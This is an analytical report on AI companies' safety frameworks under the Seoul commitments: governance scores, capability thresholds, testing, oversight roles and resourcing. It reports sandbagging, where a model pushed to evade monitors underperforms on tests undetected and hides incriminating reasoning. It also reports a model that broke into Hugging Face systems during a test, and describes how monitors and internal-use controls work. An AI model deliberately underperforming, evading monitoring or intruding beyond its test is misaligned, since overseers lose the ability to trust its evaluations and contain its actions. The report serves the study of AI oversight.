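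The comparison is least fair where it requires numerical estimates. Airlines and reactor operators can estimate failure rates from decades of operation and from components that behave consistently. Nobody has comparable data on how often a new model will help someone build a weapon. An AI company that wrote down a probability might score better without knowing any more about the risk. Even the highest scores for risk analysis are low, which fits this explanation, because the best-resourced developers have not found a convincing way to do it either.

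The documents also differ. A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can inspect the site and read confidential files. Stelling and colleagues compared the standards of that whole system with public policies that companies wrote for themselves. Some of the missing material may exist inside the companies, and some of it, such as the details of security controls, probably should stay there.

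The yardstick works much better for governance. Appointing a senior risk officer or giving internal auditors a role requires no new science, and other industries have done both for years, so the field's youth is a weak excuse for low scores. The median score for having a dedicated risk officer is zero, and the overall median for governance is 20%, compared with 75% for the best provisions combined.

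The combined score of 54% roughly separates the two explanations. The typical framework scores 18%. The 36-point difference comes from provisions that at least one competitor has already put in writing, so it is hard to argue that nobody knows how to write them. No company has written provisions that would earn the remaining 46 points, and immaturity may account for much of that gap.

The 54% is probably somewhat too high. It is based on the highest of twelve partly subjective scores for each criterion, so inflated scores tend to end up in the total. Some provisions would also be hard to copy. Amazon leads on protecting models from theft because it describes the encryption and key management of its own cloud business, which a small developer does not have.

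The scores are more useful for finding gaps than for ranking companies. The difference between Anthropic and Cohere is too large to be an accident of scoring, but the one-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind means very little. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and by November 2026 METR listed version 3.4.

### Scores for what companies did

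In 2023, before the Seoul summit, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) evaluates whether they acted on them, using a rubric based on the commitments to score what the companies had made public about their conduct.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The top six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Each scored at least 60%, and all six later had a Seoul framework. Membership may not be the reason, since these companies also have large policy and safety teams, and researchers can find more when a company publishes more.

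The study also found that the White House commitments were often unclear about what a company had to do to satisfy them. The researchers had to decide this themselves, so another team could have arrived at different scores. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments or report progress to the public, and more than two years later it was still highly uncertain what companies had done to fulfil them.

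OpenAI's 83% here and 33% from SaferAI are compatible because the first measures public conduct against fairly loose promises and the second measures the wording of a single document against a demanding ideal. Anyone who quotes a compliance score should say whether it measures conduct or wording.

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute index covers companies' conduct as well as their written policies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains, from safety frameworks to current harms. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

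The grades for safety frameworks alone ran from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The reviewers complained that companies rarely state thresholds in numbers, and that independent oversight and the authority to stop a release remain weak. These complaints closely match SaferAI's findings but do not independently confirm them, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although the reviewers decided the grades themselves. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding.

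xAI has a framework and Z.ai has none, yet Z.ai finished ahead overall. xAI did better on frameworks, with a D to Z.ai's D-, but failed on current harms, where reviewers cited reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. Having a framework is evidently a poor guide to a company's wider record.

The index has weaknesses too. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It reports that Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented their frameworks, but at least for Anthropic, this finding is based on the company's own survey answer. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence development for now, but a company could reasonably decline both and still run careful tests.

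### What the Hiroshima reports add

Companies that report under the G7's Hiroshima code answer the same questions in seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The first round's 25 reports came in gradually. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Reporting Framework*, counts 19 initial responses in April 2025, and the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* draws on 20 submissions.

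The reports are most useful for learning about practices that a safety framework may leave out. The OECD (2025) found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and limit risk, including adversarial testing and using AI tools to study how models behave. The Japanese ministry adds that participants saw internal benefits, such as better coordination. Participants have reason to praise a scheme they joined, but staff plausibly learn something when they have to collect answers from several departments.

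Comparing companies is difficult. Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a university in Mexico, notes that most first-round reports described risk management in general terms with few numbers. Some organisations wrote about particular models and others about the whole company.

The reports also do little to fill the gaps in the Seoul record. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had filed a substantive report, and all three already had detailed frameworks. Meta, xAI and Mistral had filed nothing, although all are based in G7 countries.

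### The Chinese signatories

Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that none of them has published a framework. Zhipu signed in May 2024, while MiniMax and 01.AI signed only days before the deadline. Twelve of the seventeen other signatories published one, which is a real difference, though three companies are a very small group. Five of the eight signatories without a framework are not Chinese: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitments, so they cannot have broken them.

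Chinese companies have made similar promises at home. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them throughout their life with methods such as red-teaming, and manage security vulnerabilities. An update in July 2025 added a pledge to assess the risk of misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

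These pledges could substitute for part of a Seoul framework, since they are close to commitment I, on assessing risk across a model's lifecycle. METR's March 2025 index links to a Carnegie article on how the Chinese commitments mirror the Seoul ones. But the pledges Zhang and colleagues describe include no thresholds for intolerable risk and no promise to halt development. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require frameworks with capability thresholds, which suggests they do not consider the domestic commitments equivalent.

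Chinese law is stricter than the Seoul commitments in one respect. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, and they cannot decide for themselves whether they passed. However, the assessments mainly concern political content, discrimination, individual rights and reliability. A national governance framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is not binding.

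Public evidence of testing for severe risks is scarce. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of thirteen Chinese developers by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China. The survey found that three had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking without releasing the results. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them judge Chinese companies in context. The reviewers found Z.ai more open than other Chinese developers, but attributed its rating largely to the regulations it operates under rather than to its own leadership on safety.

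For Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the fair entry under the duty to publish is "no", with the December 2025 date beside it (June 2026 for Zhipu). Under the duty to assess severe risks before release, the fair entry is "not known" unless the company has disclosed a test. China already has a suitable model, a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A signatory could adapt it, name the people responsible and publish the result.

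## Turning intolerable risk into thresholds and tests

A company with a published framework still has to decide what to measure. Commitments I to III call for a risk assessment, thresholds and safeguards, but they don't specify how to turn "intolerable risk" into a test that staff can run before a launch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar methods, all working backwards from a harm they want to prevent.

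### From a feared harm to an evaluation gate

The company starts by choosing a way harm could occur. For the biology model from earlier, a person with some scientific training who lacks practical laboratory skills might try to make a known pathogen with the model's help. The industry calls such a description a threat model. It has to cover who causes the harm and what the AI contributes, because "biological risk" alone gives testers nothing to look for.

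OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even a grave danger can have no threshold if the company has no good way to test for it. Nuclear weapons have none, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

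The next step is to set a capability threshold by describing the ability that would make the harm possible. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines this threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes.

Then the company needs tests that indicate whether a model has the ability. Testers use substitutes, such as questions about failed laboratory work, because they can't ask a novice to make a weapon with the model's help. OpenAI sets a score in advance for each of its automated tests, and a model that reaches the score may have crossed the threshold. For stronger evidence, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming or a study in a real laboratory.

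The company also decides when to test a model and how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. A model may score poorly because it refuses to answer or because the testers gave it poor tools, and an attacker might get around both problems. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. If it planned to release the weights, it would also consider training the model further, as an attacker could. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding better techniques after a release.

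Companies don't always manage this. In its log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It considered the risk low that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities. It also finished one round of tests three days late, and responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. Outsiders probably wouldn't have discovered either lapse on their own.

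Because models improve between tests, labs need a warning before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to flag models that may reach those levels before the next full assessment. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold margin for growth in the scale of training. The company later conceded that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has applied another kind of margin by treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

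Finally, the company attaches safeguards to the threshold and gives someone the decision, which turns the threshold from a description into an evaluation gate.

### Help with biological weapons in three frameworks

All three companies have thresholds that cover biological weapons. "CBRN" in the table stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | Wording in brief | What the company requires |
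|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that lets them create known threats | Strong security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the whole process "without human intervention" | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
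| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Material risk of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" | Acceptable residual risk before external release; adequate security |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same, plus a safety case and a recommended security level |
| Anthropic, threshold revised in May 2026 | "novel chemical/biological weapons production" | Risk Reports covering all deployed models |

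OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ mainly in who gets the help and whether the threat is new. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk and Critical if it creates a new kind of risk. The company's biological tests measure whether a model gives useful information at five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, and whether it can work directly with relevant tools. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group considers the scores, the reliability of the tests and any other evidence, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.

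*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, points out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. A halt is a reasonable substitute while the safeguards are undefined, and it is stricter than anything in the High level. But the company must then write the conditions for resuming work after the threshold has begun to hurt its interests. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document in August 2026, when it already believed that a model might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

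Google DeepMind defines its biological levels by potential harm. A model reaches the critical level if, in certain "reference scenarios", it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company does not describe the scenarios in the framework or put a number on "severe". It tests each new frontier model before the first external release with what it calls early warning evaluations, although it may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

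A model at the critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind also recommends security at "level 2+", adapted from a scale by the research organisation RAND, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers. This is only a recommendation, and the company can accept weaker security if, for instance, that matches what others apply to similar models. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the framework doesn't identify its members.

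Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels, which are numbered sets of safeguards. Under the rules it described in October 2024, a model that reached certain capability thresholds had to move up to the ASL-3 standard for security, deployment or both. The planned deployment safeguards had four layers: checks on who gets access, filters that scan requests and answers as they appear, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways round the filters. For security, no single employee would have lasting access to the model weights. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs", a more demanding test than helping a novice.

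Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes results for individual models in these reports and in system cards, and decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer, but it does not decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

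These definitions measure a model's help against a baseline. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. If they compared each model with the previous year's models instead, each release could look almost harmless while the total help available to a novice kept growing.

The companies consider rival models again later, when they judge residual risk. Google DeepMind may count a release as adding little risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the competitor. Competition can therefore reduce what a company does about a model that has crossed the threshold, even though it cannot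 move the model back below it.

### What Seoul asked of thresholds

Commitment II calls for an explanation of the thresholds, examples of intolerable situations, outside input and checks on how close a model is.

OpenAI gives the fullest explanation, because a reader can apply its five criteria to any proposed danger. The company partly credits Meta's framework for the criteria and notes that its own Capabilities Reports parallel Anthropic's practice. OpenAI had a framework before Seoul but Meta did not, so if the summit's deadline prompted Meta to write one, Seoul may have indirectly influenced OpenAI's revised criteria.

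Google DeepMind explains its general method but not why it set the biological level where it did. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it sharpened its critical levels in the September 2025 revision to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, but this does not explain the cut-off. The company cites British government guidance on frontier safety among the work that informed its framework, so governments had some influence on the document. In the change log for its May 2026 revision, Anthropic says only that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern".

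OpenAI again does better on examples. It compares the new threats at its Critical level to the most dangerous class of biological agents on a US government list, and describes a possible outcome of millions of deaths. Google DeepMind's reference scenarios may contain equally specific examples, but they are unpublished, so readers can't use them to judge whether the company has set its threshold too high.

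All three companies monitor in some way how close a model is to a threshold. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and tracked levels match this part of the Seoul text most directly. OpenAI executives also said in June 2025 that they expected upcoming models to reach the High level for biology, according to Fortune (2025). None of the three policies provides a public score showing how far a model is from a threshold.

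Outside input is the hardest of these elements to find. OpenAI mentions academics, industry bodies and the US government, and Google DeepMind mentions outside experts and governments, but both add qualifiers such as "where appropriate". Neither identifies an adviser who changed a biological threshold. In the clearest case of outside influence, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 after readers pointed out that it could mean two things. That change was small and did not concern biological risk.

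Of the elements that METR looks for in all twelve frameworks, the intention to draw out a model's full abilities is most often missing. This omission is more serious than vague outside input, because a company with well-chosen thresholds and a strict rule for halting could still pass a dangerous model if its testers did not try hard enough to draw out its abilities.

### Where the tests fall short

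A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate a capable model from a more capable one. The best-documented recent case is in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It also had experts assess the model against a well-protected browser and operating system.

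Saturation matters because many of these tests can help show that a model lacks a capability but cannot establish that it has one. Once every new model passes such a test, it can no longer rule anything out. If the biology model cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work, it probably cannot guide a novice through the whole process, but if it answers them all, it may still fail to help a real person in a laboratory. OpenAI likewise says that some of its own tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

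The company then has two honest options. It can pay for better evidence, such as a laboratory study, or it can treat the threshold as crossed and apply the safeguards. OpenAI did both in turn for Astra's cybersecurity skills. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed the finding on 1 September after more tests.

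Treating a threshold as crossed is the safer option when laboratory studies are slow, but the company still needs to know whether the model is approaching the next level. For biology, that means testing whether the model can help create threats that do not yet exist. Such a test is hard to grade because there is no known answer, and a correct answer could itself be dangerous.

Replacing tests also makes it harder to compare models over time. After releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It put the new results in an appendix to the system card and added a note in the main text. This is good practice because readers comparing two models need to know whether their results come from the same test.

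A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies use low scores to rule out a danger, so sandbagging could falsely reassure them. A high score would still be informative, since a model cannot easily fake knowledge it doesn't have.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives evidence that this is possible. When the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. It was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI says that these results come mostly from experiments in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. The experiments show an ability to hide but give little evidence of how often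 a model would use it unprompted.

The *Preparedness Framework* already required testers to find a way to overcome sandbagging or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. The second option is sensible, but testers can apply it only if they suspect that the model is holding back. Google DeepMind instead tracks the ability to evade oversight as a separate capability level. It periodically assesses the risk from any model that reaches that level, including during high-risk internal use, without first having to catch the model sandbagging.

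Even with a perfect test, people would still have to interpret the wording of the thresholds. "Meaningful" assistance could mean saving someone an afternoon or making the difference between failure and success. The April 2025 critique of OpenAI objects that the framework specifies no level of assurance and contains almost nothing about the tests, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, since the framework describes the kinds of test and how staff should elicit the model's abilities. But it gives no pass marks, so two careful readers with the same results could disagree about whether a model is High.

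A numerical threshold can still be hard to interpret and apply. Anthropic defined its AI research threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, which is much easier to reach if other bottlenecks remain. The company chose the first meaning. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Because of this difficulty, it had already promised to report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it judged that the model had crossed the threshold.

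This is a good way to handle a vague threshold, because the extra work can go ahead without first settling where the threshold lies. Doing it for every danger would take a lot of resources. Google DeepMind accepts the subjectivity more openly, stating that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing.

### From a capability to a level of risk

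Seoul asks for thresholds of risk, while most of the companies' thresholds describe abilities. The two are related roughly like this:

*expected extra harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success*

Capability tests mainly inform the middle term. Suppose, for illustration, that the biology model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. This adds 0.018 successful attacks a year if there are two attempts, and 0.18 if there are 20. If a successful attack could kill between 50 and 5,000 people, the estimate ranges from about one to 900 additional expected deaths a year, even though the model's ability is the same throughout.

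This uncertainty is the main argument for capability thresholds. A company can test a model before release, but some of the harms it wants to prevent have never happened, as OpenAI notes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) adds that each new level of capability brings new complexity, which makes rigorous safety cases hard to write. A precise-looking probability could also do harm if it was mostly guesswork and executives used it to justify a release.

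A threshold based on an ability does not show how much risk the company accepts, as two OpenAI documents illustrate. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The *Preparedness Framework* covers only harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Yet both describe help to novices in almost identical terms. The same wording can hardly mark the point at which risk becomes intolerable for such different amounts of harm.

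Capability thresholds work better as triggers than as limits. When a model crosses one, the company should start extra tests and safeguards without waiting for an estimate of the probability of harm, which nobody can calculate well. When the company decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, it implicitly estimates how likely attempts to cause harm are and how serious the consequences would be. Writing down those estimates, even as wide ranges, would let others see which assumption the decision depends on.

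The companies have moved some way towards this. OpenAI now says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN risks, and Anthropic says its Risk Reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "expected harm", which also implies a probability, but it doesn't give one. None of this is a published limit on the risk they will accept.

### Tests during training and internal use

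The Seoul commitments call for assessments before and during training only "as appropriate", and the companies make most of their checks for biological misuse at external release. They do this because the harm requires someone who wants to use the model as a weapon, and far fewer people have access to it inside the company than after release. Google DeepMind requires no special deployment safeguards for internal use of a model at its biological levels, because it considers existing controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient against insiders.

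A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, so security has to be in place before the final tests show how much the company needs it. OpenAI requires appropriate security controls while it develops a High model, and starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. It will also test a checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. Google DeepMind checks for large gains in ability when it completes a round of post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's abilities and behavior. Both approaches depend on the company correctly anticipating what the model can do.

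That assumption failed at OpenAI in 2026, in cybersecurity rather than biology. During a test meant to show whether its hacking skills were dangerous, an unreleased model broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

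OpenAI's new rules need less foresight. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company now monitors all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the work. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models it covers. Comparing a new model with Sol takes less judgement than deciding whether it could carry out a novel attack, but the rule would still fail if OpenAI badly underestimated a model again.

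Some labs now also require checks before certain internal uses. By September 2026, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Google DeepMind requires a review before staff use a model for high-risk work, such as automating AI research, if the model has reached the relevant level for AI research or evading oversight. Neither check tests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still places protection against misuse at the external deployment stage, while its measures for research and internal use concentrate on containing the model and monitoring its behavior.

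OpenAI has also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says it is working on a framework for doing so. Such a requirement would give the Seoul phrase "as appropriate" a definite meaning for at least one kind of training. A dated document for each run, even one that only a government institute could read in full, would let someone outside the company confirm that the assessment came before training continued.

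## Assigning people, authority and resources

A test result can stop a release only if it reaches someone with the authority to stop it. In commitment VI, the Seoul signatories promised to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" for the work in commitments I to V. Safety frameworks usually describe at least some of these roles but rarely give the number of people or the amount of computing power assigned to them.

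### Who decides at four companies

Microsoft adopted its framework in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs. In the table, "not known" means that the public evidence does not settle the question.

| Company | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | What reaches the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who also draft the Risk Report | Other staff and, usually, outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, when the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Approved Risk Reports with internal feedback; quarterly updates on reported breaches |
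| OpenAI | Staff, sometimes with outside evaluators | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | Whatever its Safety and Security Committee requires |
| Google DeepMind | Staff | Not known | An "appropriate governance function" | Not known | Not known |
| Microsoft | Staff, sometimes with outside experts | Staff who write the deployment recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Not known | General oversight, with no specified report |

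Of the labs, Anthropic most clearly makes one person responsible. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and handles reports of breaches. In October 2024, the company announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder in this post is hard for colleagues to ignore, but one who is also chief science officer has an interest in the research that the policy might delay.

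The officer and the chief executive jointly approve each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it, so either can apparently block a plan. The policy's governance section doesn't explain what happens if they disagree or who can dismiss the officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report only after this approval, but they have to approve it themselves if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. This exception is sensible because executives who want to launch will be tempted to argue that their competitors are just as dangerous.

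Anthropic has loosened one internal check. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called for "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in a draft report. Version 3.4 requires only that the company seek comprehensive internal feedback, so the reviewers no longer have to be separate from the drafters.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. An appendix to the Preparedness Framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so the advisers' positions depend on the people they may need to contradict. OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these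 decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI's history shows how hard it can be for a board to use such power. In November 2023, before the framework existed, the board fired chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, then lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). The dispute was not about a test result, but it may still make later directors wary of overruling management.

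Microsoft's framework specifies by office who decides whether to approve a model. Staff send these officers the test results and a recommendation, and the officers must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out what the model can do. Because the framework also lets "their delegates" decide, outsiders can't tell how senior the person approving a particular model was. Google DeepMind's framework is less specific. The February 2025 version gave examples of bodies that might approve a response to a dangerous capability, including an AGI Safety Council, but the 2026 version refers only to a governance function.

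A framework can also stay the same while the teams responsible for it change. Aleksander Mądry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests for the dangers in the framework, moved to another role in July 2024. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also stepped down by April 2025, when a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work.

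In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its team for assessing catastrophic model risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. According to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken on areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. For commitment VI, it matters more that OpenAI had not previously named the executive this work reports to.

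OpenAI also merged its safety organisation with research in 2026. TNW reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the change as a way of embedding safety in research. Safety staff who work beside the developers may see problems earlier and get them fixed more easily. But if the same managers are responsible for finishing a model and for finding reasons to delay it, the company needs someone outside their reporting line to hear disagreements.

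### Why "sufficient resources" is so hard to check

To judge whether a company has enough resources, an outsider would need to know how many people work on severe risks, how much computing power they can use and how long they have before a launch. The outsider would also need something to compare each figure with, since a hundred safety researchers might be plenty for a company that releases one model a year but far too few for one that releases a model every month.

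In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to a new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Fortune (2024) describes the pledge as 20% of the company's existing computing resources. Because AI companies expand so quickly, a fixed amount of computing power can soon become a much smaller share of the total. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

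The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Zvi's commentary on the departures, *OpenAI*, presents Leike's account as a complaint that the company gave the team too few resources despite its public pledge. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its broader research, according to Fortune (2024). Within days, it signed the Seoul commitments and promised "sufficient resources".

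Leike was well placed to know what the team received, but he had just resigned in protest and gave no usage figure. OpenAI published no record that could settle this. Because the pledge ran over four years, OpenAI could have kept it by giving the team most of the computing power near the end, so nobody outside could have shown in May 2024 that it was behind schedule. After OpenAI disbanded the team, nobody could check the pledge in its original form, even if former members kept the same access to computing power.

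To make the commitment checkable, OpenAI would have had to state what the 20% was a percentage of, set a yearly minimum, say what would happen if the team closed, and report how much compute the team used. Without that report, the public could learn the company's intention from the 20% figure but very little about what it did.

Current headcounts are rare, and the best available one for OpenAI comes from its court battle with Elon Musk. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, described the company's safety teams there, and thevergetoday's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports a total of about 200. That total includes people who work on guardrails, the Preparedness Framework, alignment, investigations and the document describing how models should behave. Many of them may spend little time on the severe risks that the Seoul commitments cover,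 and the total does not show how many could work on a test before a particular launch.

OpenAI has disclosed how much computing power its monitoring uses. This is evidence that the company devotes resources to one safeguard, but the figure can't be compared with the 2023 pledge, which was about research.

Anthropic assigns its Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", nearly the same wording as commitment VI. The shared phrase could reflect Seoul's influence, though it is also ordinary corporate language. The policy contains no headcount or computing budget. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safeguards and promises to report whether it meets them. It describes the roadmap as a way to force progress on work that would otherwise be hard to prioritise and resource, and admits that this work can conflict with immediate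 commercial priorities.

Goals have an advantage over budgets because a company can spend a lot on safety and achieve little. But a company that expects to be short of staff can set easier goals, and the public will see it meet them. Anthropic says it will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it, though readers would need to see the budget to know whether the goal was easy from the start.

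Missed deadlines may be the most practical evidence of a shortage. Anthropic's late round of tests, and its decision to space the rounds further apart, suggest that staff did not have enough time to test thoroughly at the original pace. Outsiders who can't see the budget can still look for late or dropped tests and for reports published after the model's release. None of these proves that the company spent too little, since a difficult test can run late on any budget, but a repeated pattern would be hard to explain otherwise.

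### Channels for reporting breaches

Staff often know about a missed test or an ignored rule long before anyone else. A reporting channel is supposed to get that knowledge to someone who can act on it, including when the problem is the reporting employee's own manager.

Anthropic has the more detailed reporting channel of the two leading American labs described here. Employees can report a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a report about the officer's conduct goes to at least one board member. The company promises to investigate, document its findings and protect the reporter from retaliation. Every quarter it updates the board on all such reports, including unsubstantiated ones, so executives can't keep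 a complaint from the board by rejecting it. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

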